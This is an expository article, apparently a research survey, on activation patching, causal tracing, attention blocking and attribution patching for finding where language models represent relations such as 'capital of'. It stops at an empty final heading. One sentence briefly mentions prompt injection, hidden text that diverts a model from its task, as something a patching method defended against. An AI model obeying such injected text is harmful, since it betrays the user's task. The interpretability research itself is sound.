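# Causal Methods for Isolating Relational Knowledge in Language Models

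## What it means to find a relation inside a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. After training on large amounts of writing, it can complete many sentences that state facts. Given "The capital of France is", for example, it predicts "Paris". Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) uses the example (France, capital of, Paris), where the relation "capital of" connects the subject, France, to the object, Paris. Many researchers call the subject the "entity".

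In the prompt "The capital of France is", the subject is France, the relation is "capital of", and the model has to supply the object, Paris. The subject and the relation can change independently. Replacing France with Japan changes the right answer to Tokyo, and replacing "capital of" with "official language of" changes it to French. The question is whether the model also represents them separately, with an internal state that stands for "capital of" and would work with any country. Isolating a relation means finding such a state and showing that it works this way. To test this, researchers use causal methods, altering a state while the model is running and observing how the answer changes. Most of these studies use short prompts and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much larger, and the results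 may not carry over to them.

### The model as a grid of hidden states

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states of a prompt form a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, so the five tokens of "The capital of France is" produce 5 × 32 = 160 hidden states.

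Each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this as

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, a(i, ℓ) is the output of that layer's attention part, and m(i, ℓ) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Every hidden state is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel that each layer reads from and writes to.

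Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for every position it can draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position's state. An MLP works on one position at a time, transforming what the state already holds. Much of the research on factual recall finds that MLPs also add facts the model learned in training.

Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "The capital of France is", the hidden states at "capital" contain no information about France, because "France" comes later. Only the final token, "is", can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the last hidden state at that position. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for looking for relations at the final token.

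Word order matters for the same reason. In "The capital of France is", the states at "France" can already contain something about capitals. In "Given France, the capital of this country is", the relation comes after "France", so the states at "France" would be identical if the prompt went on to ask for the currency.

### The usual account of recall

Most researchers start from an account in which the model recalls a fact in three steps. Early layers, mainly their MLPs, add many attributes of the subject to the state at the subject's last token, such as "France". Information about the relation then reaches the final token. In later layers, attention at the final token uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state, and the model predicts "Paris". Geva and colleagues arrived at this account in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models, partly by blocking attention between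 chosen positions.

Later work has kept the three-step outline, which describes the order of events fairly well but is a poor guide to how many places in the model take part. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied the enrichment of the subject in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They found that enrichment usually takes several layers, often with unneeded layers in between, and that for most facts at least one other set of layers can do the same work. For facts that depend on a date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports two parallel routes in four open-weight models. The date can adjust the subject's state, or the final token can draw on the date directly,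 and most queries use both routes.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A simple way to look for a relation is to train a probe, a small classifier that names the relation from the final-token state alone. A researcher collects these states from prompts about capitals, languages and currencies, then fits the probe to them. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the relation is decodable from the state. The probes in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) reach about 90 percent accuracy when choosing among five relations.

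Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe is separate from the language model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information. For example, a probe for "capital of" might detect a trace of the word "capital" that plays no part in the model's choice of "Paris". Barez and colleagues add that later layers may never use the information, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can find patterns in noise.

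A probe can read information from a model that has little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's hidden state into many components, called features, and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped that answer between "True" and "False" in 13 to 27 percent of cases. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped it in about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped it in 1 percent. The difference between the first two groups was smaller when they repeated the test over five resamples of the data (10.5 against 5.9 percent). Features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had some effect, but importance to the probe was a poor guide to what drove the answer. *Extracting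 Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a sharper example, using models that predict artificial sequences. In one of its two settings, probes could read out an estimate very well, but replacing that estimate had essentially no effect on the output.

Conversely, poor probe results do not prove that a state is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer states changed the count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those states.

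To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) bases this on a definition by the philosopher David Lewis, under which one event depends causally on another if the first happens when the second does and would not have happened without it. Researchers can create both situations in a language model by running it once as normal and once with a single hidden state changed, then comparing the outputs.

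The most common causal method is activation patching. The researcher records a hidden state while the model processes one prompt (the donor), then substitutes it for the corresponding state while the model processes another (the receiver). Suppose the donor is "The official language of France is" and the receiver is "The capital of France is". If the model's answer to the receiver changes from "Paris" to "French", the patched state held something that the later layers use.

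Interventions can also miss information that the model uses, since removing it may change nothing if another part of the network holds a copy. The choice of what to measure also matters. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, altered features linked to relations such as "opposite of" but measured the effect on a probe, so they make no causal claim about the words the model itself would produce.

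### Three tests for an isolated relation

A patch that turns "Paris" into "French" has moved something, but perhaps not the relation alone. The donor prompt was itself about France, so its state may simply have carried the finished answer. Calling a relation isolated requires more, and three tests are reasonable:

1. **New subjects.** The state makes the model apply the relation to whatever subject the receiver contains.
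2. **No old answer.** The state does not bring along the answer that belonged to the donor's subject.
3. **Other wordings.** The state still works when the receiver expresses its request differently from the donor.

Patching from a donor prompt with a different subject and relation can test both whether the relation transfers to a new subject and whether the model copies the donor's answer. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) patches the final-token state from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. If the model still answers "Paris", the patch has not changed the answer. "French" means the model has applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject, and "Japanese" means it has copied the donor's answer. Across four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, 79 to 86 percent of patches at each model's best layer gave the "French" type of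 result, and at most 11 percent gave the "Japanese" type.

Something similar happens when the model can find the answer in the prompt instead of having to recall it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) took a middle-layer state from a prompt asking for the city in one story and inserted it into a prompt with a different story and a different question. The model then named the second story's city. They studied 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters, so this is one of the few results that extends well beyond small models.

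There is less evidence on wording. Agarwal used only one sentence pattern for each relation, so those results cannot show whether a relation state works across different wordings. Wang and colleagues inserted relation states into ordinary questions. With the state for "capital of" inserted, "What is the currency of Germany?" should produce "Berlin". For country capitals, this method gave the intended answer 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent for adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the user really wanted the capital. This is good evidence that a relation state can work outside the sentence it came from. However, Wang and colleagues also found that the effects of relation and subject were harder to tell apart in prompts that put the relation before the subject.

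The language of a prompt is harder to separate from the relation than other aspects of its wording. According to *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), at some layers the final-token state encodes both the relation and the language in which to answer, but not yet the object. A state taken from an English prompt may therefore encode that the answer should be in English, as well as the relation "capital of". It could pass the tests for new subjects and old answers and still contain more than the relation.

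All three tests are also somewhat coarse if researchers score them only by whether the answer changes. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, show why, using subjects instead of relations. They recorded how hidden states changed when one subject replaced another in a question, then added that change to a question about a different relation. In Llama-3.2-1B, this gave 49 percent less error than predicting no change. But it mostly reproduced a shift common to both questions and did not reliably reproduce the part specific to each relation, which a count of changed answers would not have shown.

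### What a state contains and what it does

A state that passes every test may still contain more than a relation. The tests measure its effect on the output at a given layer and in a given prompt, but its content may also include information that the model doesn't use there.

Wang and colleagues conflate a state's causal effects with the information it contains. They report middle-layer states at the final token that "solely express" the causal effects of relations, and conclude that these states encode the relation with no leakage of subject information. Their experiments support the claim about effects, but the claim about content goes further than the evidence. Suppose a state from the Japan prompt holds a faint trace of Japan. After the patch, later layers still use the intact states at "France", which could easily outweigh that trace. The model would then answer "French", and the state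 would look purely relational. In a prompt with a weaker subject, or none, the trace might affect the answer.

Wang and colleagues also converted hidden states directly into likely words. For the France prompt, an early-to-middle layer gave words such as "city", which fits a state about capitals. But a list of the most likely words omits anything weakly represented or stored in a form that the conversion cannot detect. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe's low accuracy does not show that a property is absent either. Researchers can test whether a state's effect is only relational under stated conditions, but it is hard to see what experiment could prove that the state contains only a relation.

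A relation can also be present without determining the answer. When Agarwal patched complete final-token states in late layers, the model usually gave the donor's whole answer. But adding a vector that represented only the difference between two relations still produced the intended answer at those depths in 41 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model. Agarwal interprets this to mean that relation information persists in late layers but is overridden by information about the specific answer. The experiment shows only that late layers still respond to relation information when a researcher supplies it.

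### Who wants to isolate relations

A reliable effect may be enough for people who want to steer a model's answers. In a small example, the "Berlin" experiment changes what the model answers without retraining it. Variengien and Winsor used their method against prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document diverts the model from its task. Their method raised Pythia-12b's accuracy on a question-answering test with such distractions from 15.5 to 97.5 percent. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering method tuned on one kind of prompt may fail on another.

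A patch can succeed without showing how the model normally reaches its answer, so researchers who want to explain recall need more than a working intervention. A related problem arises when researchers edit a fact by changing a model's parameters, for example so that it gives a new name for a company's chief executive. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that locating a fact by experiment does not indicate which layers to edit. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because an edit may work by interrupting a step that recall has to pass through, even if the fact is not stored there.

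## Setting up a patching experiment

Activation patching can detect only what differs between two prompts. If the donor and receiver prompts both use the relation "capital of", a state that encodes this relation will be almost the same in both, so swapping it will have almost no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. The first step is therefore to choose which words should differ between the prompts.

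### Choosing the two prompts

Starting from "The capital of France is", a researcher can change the subject, the relation or both.

| Change | Second prompt | What a patch can find | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | The capital of Japan is | States that carry the subject or the answer | Where the relation is, since both prompts share it |
| Relation only | The language of France is | States that carry the relation or the answer | Whether a state holds the request for a language or already holds "French" |
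| Both | The language of Japan is | Whether the relation works with a new subject ("French") or brings its old answer ("Japanese") | If the answer is "Japanese", whether the state held the subject and relation separately or only the finished answer |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of a relation-only pair, in which one prompt asks which city the Colosseum is in and the other asks which country. According to the paper, patching between these prompts locates the part of the model that determines which attribute it recalls. However, the late states at the final token also differ, because they already favor "Rome" or "Italy". Patching with this pair can't distinguish those states from earlier ones that encode only which attribute was requested.

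Changing both the subject and the relation solves that problem if the subjects do not overlap. For each of ten relations, Wang and colleagues took eleven subjects. They paired one subject with the relation under study to form the donor prompt, and paired each of the other ten with some other relation to form the receivers. They then repeated this with a different subject as the donor. Because donor and receiver never shared a subject, the donor's own answer could appear only if the patch had carried it over.

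The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. "Capital" and "language" are one word each, but "official language" would shift every later token by one position. This shift is a problem when patching every position, but not when patching only the final token.

Even within one sentence, the choice of words to change affects which components patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed this with a common test sentence, "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They patched attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. In GPT-2 small, three heads known as name movers copy the correct name to the output. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of them,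 whereas corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three under almost every variant of the method. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes while exploring and a wide range of prompts when confirming a hypothesis.

### Noise and matched swaps

Researchers commonly produce the corrupted run by replacing words with similar words, as in the table above, or by adding random noise to the vectors of the chosen tokens.

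Word replacement came first, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models from statistics, where it is used to study drugs, for example. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin is a mediator if it affects the disease too. To study gender bias, Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and the model's output.

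In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 percent of the time and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, the part that passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse".

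Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to facts and used noise instead. Their method, causal tracing, adds random numbers to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of such vectors. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.47 percent over 1,000 facts. They then restored hidden states from the noise-free run one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Noise is convenient because the experimenter doesn't have to write a second prompt whose tokens match the first.

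Adding noise also lets a researcher damage the relation and the subject separately. Wang and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens in one set of runs and to the relation's tokens in another, which gave them two maps of the same prompt. But noise on "capital of" removes the relation without replacing it with another. So restoring a state can show that the state helps the model recover "Paris", but it is harder to tell whether the state specifies "capital of" or something more general, such as that the answer should be a city.

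There is also evidence that noise changes more than the information it is meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched-word replacements on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with matched words. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

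Zhang and Nanda's best clue to the reason comes from the sentences about John and Mary. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a name swap, they behaved the same way with the two names reversed. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers recovered all of the model's preference for the correct name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states unlike any that occurred in training, though they call this evidence tentative. Noise also does not always exaggerate, since swaps gave the more concentrated result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

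The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues found that noise with a spread of one standard deviation instead of three did too little damage for them to measure the effect of restoration. For these reasons both guides prefer matched swaps, and Zhang and Nanda reserve noise for cases where no suitable replacement exists. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, at the original three standard deviations.

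### Three runs and two directions

Either kind of corruption leads to the same three runs. The model processes the clean prompt, then the corrupted prompt, and then one of them again with a state from the other. Write m for whatever measures the model's preference for the correct answer. The total effect of the corruption is

total effect = m(clean) − m(corrupted)

The patch can go in either direction. Denoising puts a clean state into the corrupted run, and noising puts a corrupted state into the clean run:

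denoising effect = m(corrupted run with clean state) − m(corrupted)

noising effect = m(clean) − m(clean run with corrupted state)

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and restoring one state at the final token raises it to 0.45. The denoising effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so restoring the state recovers half of the total effect. Many researchers report this fraction because it makes prompts with different starting probabilities easier to compare. The fraction becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero.

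Now suppose that inserting the corrupted version of the same state into the clean run lowers the probability of "Paris" only from 0.80 to 0.70. The noising effect is 0.10, one-seventh of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This is consistent with the denoising result because the two experiments test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as testing whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising as testing whether the state is necessary to maintain the answer.

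They explain the difference between noising and denoising with two simple circuits. In the first, the model needs both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both. In the second, the model can use either A or B. Corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works, but restoring either one brings the answer back, so denoising finds both. A researcher who uses only one method can therefore miss components. The gap between the two results is an interaction effect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally cannot establish whether that component's effect would persist if another part of the model changed.

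The literature uses "indirect effect" for both directions of patching. Meng and colleagues restore clean states, which is denoising. Vig and colleagues keep the original prompt and insert a value from the altered one, which corresponds to noising. The general formula in the survey by Mueller and colleagues also corresponds to noising, since it compares a normal run with an altered one. Two papers can therefore report indirect effects for the same component but measure different things.

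A large denoising effect is also weak evidence of where the model produced the information. A clean state from layer 15 reflects clean processing in every layer up to that point. If restoring it brings back "Paris", the useful information was there by layer 15, but an earlier layer may have added it. In the extreme case, restoring the final layer's state at the last token always restores the answer, because the model predicts the next token from that state.

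### Measuring the change

The examples so far used probability for m. The main alternatives are the logit difference and the rank of the correct answer. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

These measures can give different results for the same patch. In another invented case, "Paris" and "French" are the only possible answers, and d is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "French", so the probability of "Paris" is 1 / (1 + e^−d). The corrupted run has d = −6 and the clean run has d = +6. Three components each add 4 to d when restored.

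| Measure | Corrupted run | One component restored | All three restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −6 | −2 | +6 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Rank of "Paris" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

One component recovers a third of the gap when measured by logit difference, which is its true share. It recovers about 12 percent when measured by probability, and it has no effect on rank. Someone who tested the components one at a time and looked at rank would conclude that none of them mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures conflict. They consider accuracy and rank better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis than to searching for components.

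Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name in the sentences about John and Mary. In one experiment by Zhang and Nanda, that name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They detected both heads using logit difference, but only one using probability.

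The measure can affect which position looks important. Zhang and Nanda used matched swaps on the factual prompts to compare effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. The last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. Researchers may therefore have focused on the subject's last token partly because of how they measured the effects.

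Logit difference also has a weakness, because it doesn't show where the change came from. A patch that lowers the "French" logit by 4 and leaves the "Paris" logit unchanged also moves d from −6 to −2. Such a patch may only have damaged the model, which gave "French" a high probability in the corrupted run. Looking at the two logits separately shows which one changed. An experiment that changes both subject and relation needs at least three logits, because comparing "Paris" with "French" doesn't measure the effect on "Japanese".

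Wang and colleagues scored their transplants by the reciprocal rank of the intended answer, which is 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. This shows whether the intended answer ranked first, but not by how much. All of these measures are simplest when the answer is a single token, because longer answers also need a rule for combining the scores of their tokens.

### Windows of layers

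Researchers can patch a complete hidden state or only what one part of a layer adds to it. Patching a single addition is more specific, but it often has little effect. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of one MLP at a time, the effects were generally negligible. They therefore restored the MLP outputs of ten neighboring layers at once and moved this window through the model, plotting each result at the window's center.

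A peak at layer 17 in such a plot means that some group of ten layers around it has a large joint effect, not that layer 17 is important by itself. The joint effect can be larger than the sum of the layers' individual effects. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as summing the same layers' individual effects. They suggest that a window may block corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or that several layers may together carry out a step that none can do alone. They advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

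### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for each hidden state. The prompt "The capital of France is" has 160 hidden states in Llama-3-8B, so mapping all of them over 500 prompt pairs takes 80,000 patched runs. That is feasible for an 8-billion-parameter model, but mapping individual neurons would take far more runs, and *AtP* (2024) says the largest models may have billions of components.

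Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For each state, the researcher calculates the gradient, which describes how m would respond to a very small change, and multiplies it by the difference between the two versions of the state:

estimated effect = (donor state − receiver state) · gradient of m at the receiver state

According to *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), scoring all the connections in the network for a prompt pair takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. For 500 pairs, that is 1,000 runs and 500 backward passes, however many components the researcher scores.

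The estimate extrapolates m linearly. In the invented example above, the probability of "Paris" rises by only about 0.0025 per unit of logit difference at d = −6. A component that adds 4 to the logit difference would therefore get an estimate of 0.01, although its real effect is 0.12. Using the logit difference as m avoids this error, but the layers between the patched state and the output are also nonlinear.

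Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that these later layers cause most of the error. Corrections that considered only the patched component failed badly, and one of them produced errors above 750 percent. Their alternative adds a second-order term, which measures how the gradient itself changes along the patch:

corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the difference between the two states and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. The calculation takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. Half the absolute value of δᵀHδ, divided by the absolute value of the original estimate, also serves as a warning score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang propose screening every component with the original estimate and correcting only those with high scores. For large patches, they divide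 the change into smaller steps. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

Another correction uses a few exact patches. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports a GPT-2 test in which four components accounted for 80 percent of the error, and each component's error on one set of prompts was a good predictor of its error on another. A researcher can therefore measure the error on some prompts and correct for it on the rest. With either method, it makes sense to check the results for the few components that matter to a conclusion by patching them exactly.

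### Which facts enter the experiment

Researchers who study recall usually keep only facts that the model already gets right, because a patch cannot restore an answer that the model never gave. Many also require the expected answer to be the next token. Wang and colleagues used the prompt "Given <subject>, the <relation> of this one is" and discarded every pair for which the next token was wrong.

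| Relation | Pairs at the start | Kept for Mistral-7B | Kept for Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 253 | 230 | 230 |
| Company and chief executive | 298 | 67 | 84 |
| Product and company | 522 | 256 | 246 |
| Pokémon and evolution | 44 | 8 | 25 |

For Mistral-7B, the filter kept 91 percent of the capitals but only 22 percent of the chief executives. Any result about "chief executive of" therefore describes only the minority of companies for which the model answers readily when prompted with this one wording. These may be the most famous companies, and the model may recall facts about them differently from facts about the rest. The filter also removes some facts that the model knows. For example, if the model completes a prompt about a currency with "the euro", the filter rejects the fact because the next token is "the".

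Wang and colleagues use the filter so that they can attribute a failed transplant to the method rather than to a gap in the model's knowledge. They therefore need to check a third fact as well as the two in the prompts. For example, moving "language of" from a prompt about Japan to one about France can work only if the model's knowledge includes the language of France.

Some filters are stricter than others. Meng and colleagues let the model write freely and kept a fact if the correct answer came before any other capitalized word. The correct token had an average probability of only 27.0 percent across the facts they kept, so "known" can include quite uncertain answers. Percentages are not directly comparable between studies that use different filters, or between relations where very different shares of the facts passed the filter. Reporting the numbers before and after filtering, as Wang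 and colleagues do, at least lets readers see the problem.

### Controls

A change in the answer after a patch is evidence about a relation only if other patches do not produce the same change. Three general controls help establish this.

- **The run's own state.** The researcher records a state and puts it back into the same run at the same place. The output should not change. If it does, the code is probably patching the wrong layer or position.
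- **A random vector.** The researcher inserts random numbers, scaled to the same length as the real state. If this has a similar effect, the model is reacting to the disturbance and not to the information in the donor state.
- **An unrelated donor.** The researcher inserts a real state from a prompt with a different subject and relation from those under study, such as "The author of Hamlet is". This is a fairer comparison than a random vector, because the model produces such states in normal use.

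Suppose a state from "The language of Japan is" makes the model stop answering "Paris" to the question about France. If the state from the Hamlet prompt does the same, losing "Paris" is not evidence of a relation. The model would have to gain "French" with the first donor and not with the second. (A donor with the right relation but the wrong entity addresses a narrower problem, that of copied answers.)

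Random controls matter most when the measure has no natural zero. Kadu and colleagues looked for interactions that were at least ten times stronger when they patched two components together than when they patched one at a time. Randomly chosen directions sometimes came close to this threshold, so the team also compared each result with 200 random directions from the same run. The result exceeded 95 percent of them in 180 of 185 runs.

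An untrained model can serve as a further control. Vig and colleagues repeated their measurements in a copy of GPT-2 small with random parameters. On sentences about professions, the total effect was 0.12, compared with 112.28 in the trained model, so the trained model's effect does not come from the architecture or from the way they calculated it.

### Choosing and scoring on the same prompts

Most patching studies scan many states, pick the one with the largest effect and report its score. If they use the same prompts to pick the state and to measure its effect, the score will tend to be too high, because the state may rank first partly through chance variation on those prompts. If 160 states had no effect and their measurement errors were independent, the highest score would still average about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

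A simple remedy is to choose the state using one half of the prompts and score it on the other, as Kadu and colleagues do. For relations, the two halves should have different subjects, since several prompts about France are not independent evidence.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to correct the uncertainty when researchers score many candidates. The method starts with the fraction of the gap that a patch recovers, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For n prompt pairs drawn independently, and an accepted error rate of δ, the true average then lies within

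√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 500 pairs and an error rate of 5 percent, this margin is 0.061. For a scan of 160 states, the simplest correction divides the error rate by 160, which widens the margin to 0.094. If the best state recovers 0.50 of the gap, the researcher can then claim at least 0.40, even though it was the best of 160. Asiaee also suggests dropping clearly inferior candidates early, or controlling the share of false discoveries instead of the chance of making any.

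Researchers also often check their results after 100 prompts and decide whether to continue, but ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this repeated checking. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check and whenever they stop. A version that takes advantage of low variation in the scores needs far fewer runs. For a group of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, it took 102 prompt pairs to establish a recovery of at least 0.90, while the simpler version took 1,875.

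Because the rule sets negative values to 0, a state that helps on some prompts and hurts on others gets a positive score even if its average effect is zero. Researchers who search for weak effects should therefore also report the original values. As Asiaee acknowledges, a narrow interval shows only that the average is precise for the chosen prompts, patches and measure, not that these were the right choices for finding a relation.

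## Finding the layers and positions where a relation takes effect

To find where a relation takes effect, researchers repeat the same patch at many layers and token positions and compare the results. They usually plot these results as a heat map with one cell for each hidden state. If they patch only the final token, the plot is a single curve across the layers.

### How to read a sweep

Suppose the donor prompt is "The language of France is" and the receiver is "The capital of France is". At the position of "capital", a patch in the lowest layers should change the answer to "French", because replacing a token's starting vector is the same as replacing the word. In high layers the same patch should do nothing, because the relevant information from that token has already moved to later positions. At the final token, a patch should instead have little effect in the lowest layers, because information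 about the relation has not yet arrived there, and should change the answer in the highest layers, where the model is about to predict the next word.

The strong effect at a changed word in the first layers follows from the experiment's design. The useful results are the layer where that effect fades and the layer where the effect at the final token begins.

At the final token, though, some of the donor's relation may be present before the layer where the curve starts to rise. After a patch at layer 5, for example, attention in the remaining layers can still bring the receiver's own relation to that token. The patch succeeds only if the donor's relation is strong enough to outweigh it.

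In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) ran such a sweep on three models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Their prompts first stated that a linguist would see a student, then asked who the student would be seen by. The donor and receiver prompts named different people. Patching was effective at the subject's position in early layers and at the final token in late layers. The models could copy the answer from the prompt, so the experiment illustrates what a sweep's results generally look like, but not how a model recalls a relation.

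### Blocking attention to the final token

Patching a state tests what it contributes at a given layer. To find out when information moves between positions, Geva and colleagues (2023) blocked attention instead. They set the attention scores from the final token to chosen positions to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero, so the final token gets nothing directly from those positions in the blocked layers.

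Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 facts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28. Because information blocked in one layer might pass through a neighboring one, they blocked it across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking all the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. They concluded that the relation reaches the final token before the subject does.

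The timing held up in their further tests, but the size of the relation effect is less certain because they counted every word outside the subject as part of the relation, including the first token of the prompt when it was not in the subject. Blocking the first token caused a large drop whatever that token was. When they left it unblocked, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent, and the drop for the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. Blocking one layer at a time showed no clear relation effect in GPT-2 XL, which may mean that several layers pass the relation on.

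Both models are old, but in 2026 Popovič and Färber still described this route for the relation as part of the standard account. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) repeated the blocking experiment on 672 facts in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. GPT-2 depended strongly on the relation's tokens in very early layers and less in later ones, and the other transformers, Llama 3 and Mistral, followed the same pattern. Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention, depended on the relation's tokens only in later layers. The subject mattered in the late-middle layers of every model. Early dependence on the relation's tokens is therefore a feature of the transformers in these studies, and a model can recall facts without it.

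*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* applies the method to four newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that begin with a year. Blocking the relation words from attending to the year did little harm. The set of attention heads that drew on the subject changed far more when the relation was replaced than when the year was. This fits the view of Geva and colleagues that the final token uses the relation as a query to the subject's state.

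### Three stages at the final token

Wang and colleagues added noise to the subject and the relation in separate runs, then restored the final token's clean state at each layer. If restoring a state helps when the relation is noisy but not when the subject is noisy, that state contains information about the relation but no useful information about the subject.

Averaged over 22 types of relation, the results fell into three stages:

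| Effect at the final token | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither relation nor subject | Layers 0–3 | Layers 0–8 |
| Relation only | Layers 4–15 | Layers 9–15 |
| Relation and subject | Layers 16–31 | Layers 16–31 |

Both models have 32 layers and were trained to follow instructions or chat. The subject began to matter at the same layer in each, while the relation began to matter five layers later in Llama-2.

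Wang and colleagues looked for relation states in the second stage and tested them by moving them into other prompts. The stage boundaries are approximate. When they converted hidden states into likely words, they counted layer 16 in the relation-only stage, although it fell in the next stage in their causal results. They also measured probability, which can hide weak effects, so the subject may have had some influence in layers 4 to 15 of Mistral-7B.

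### Relation before subject

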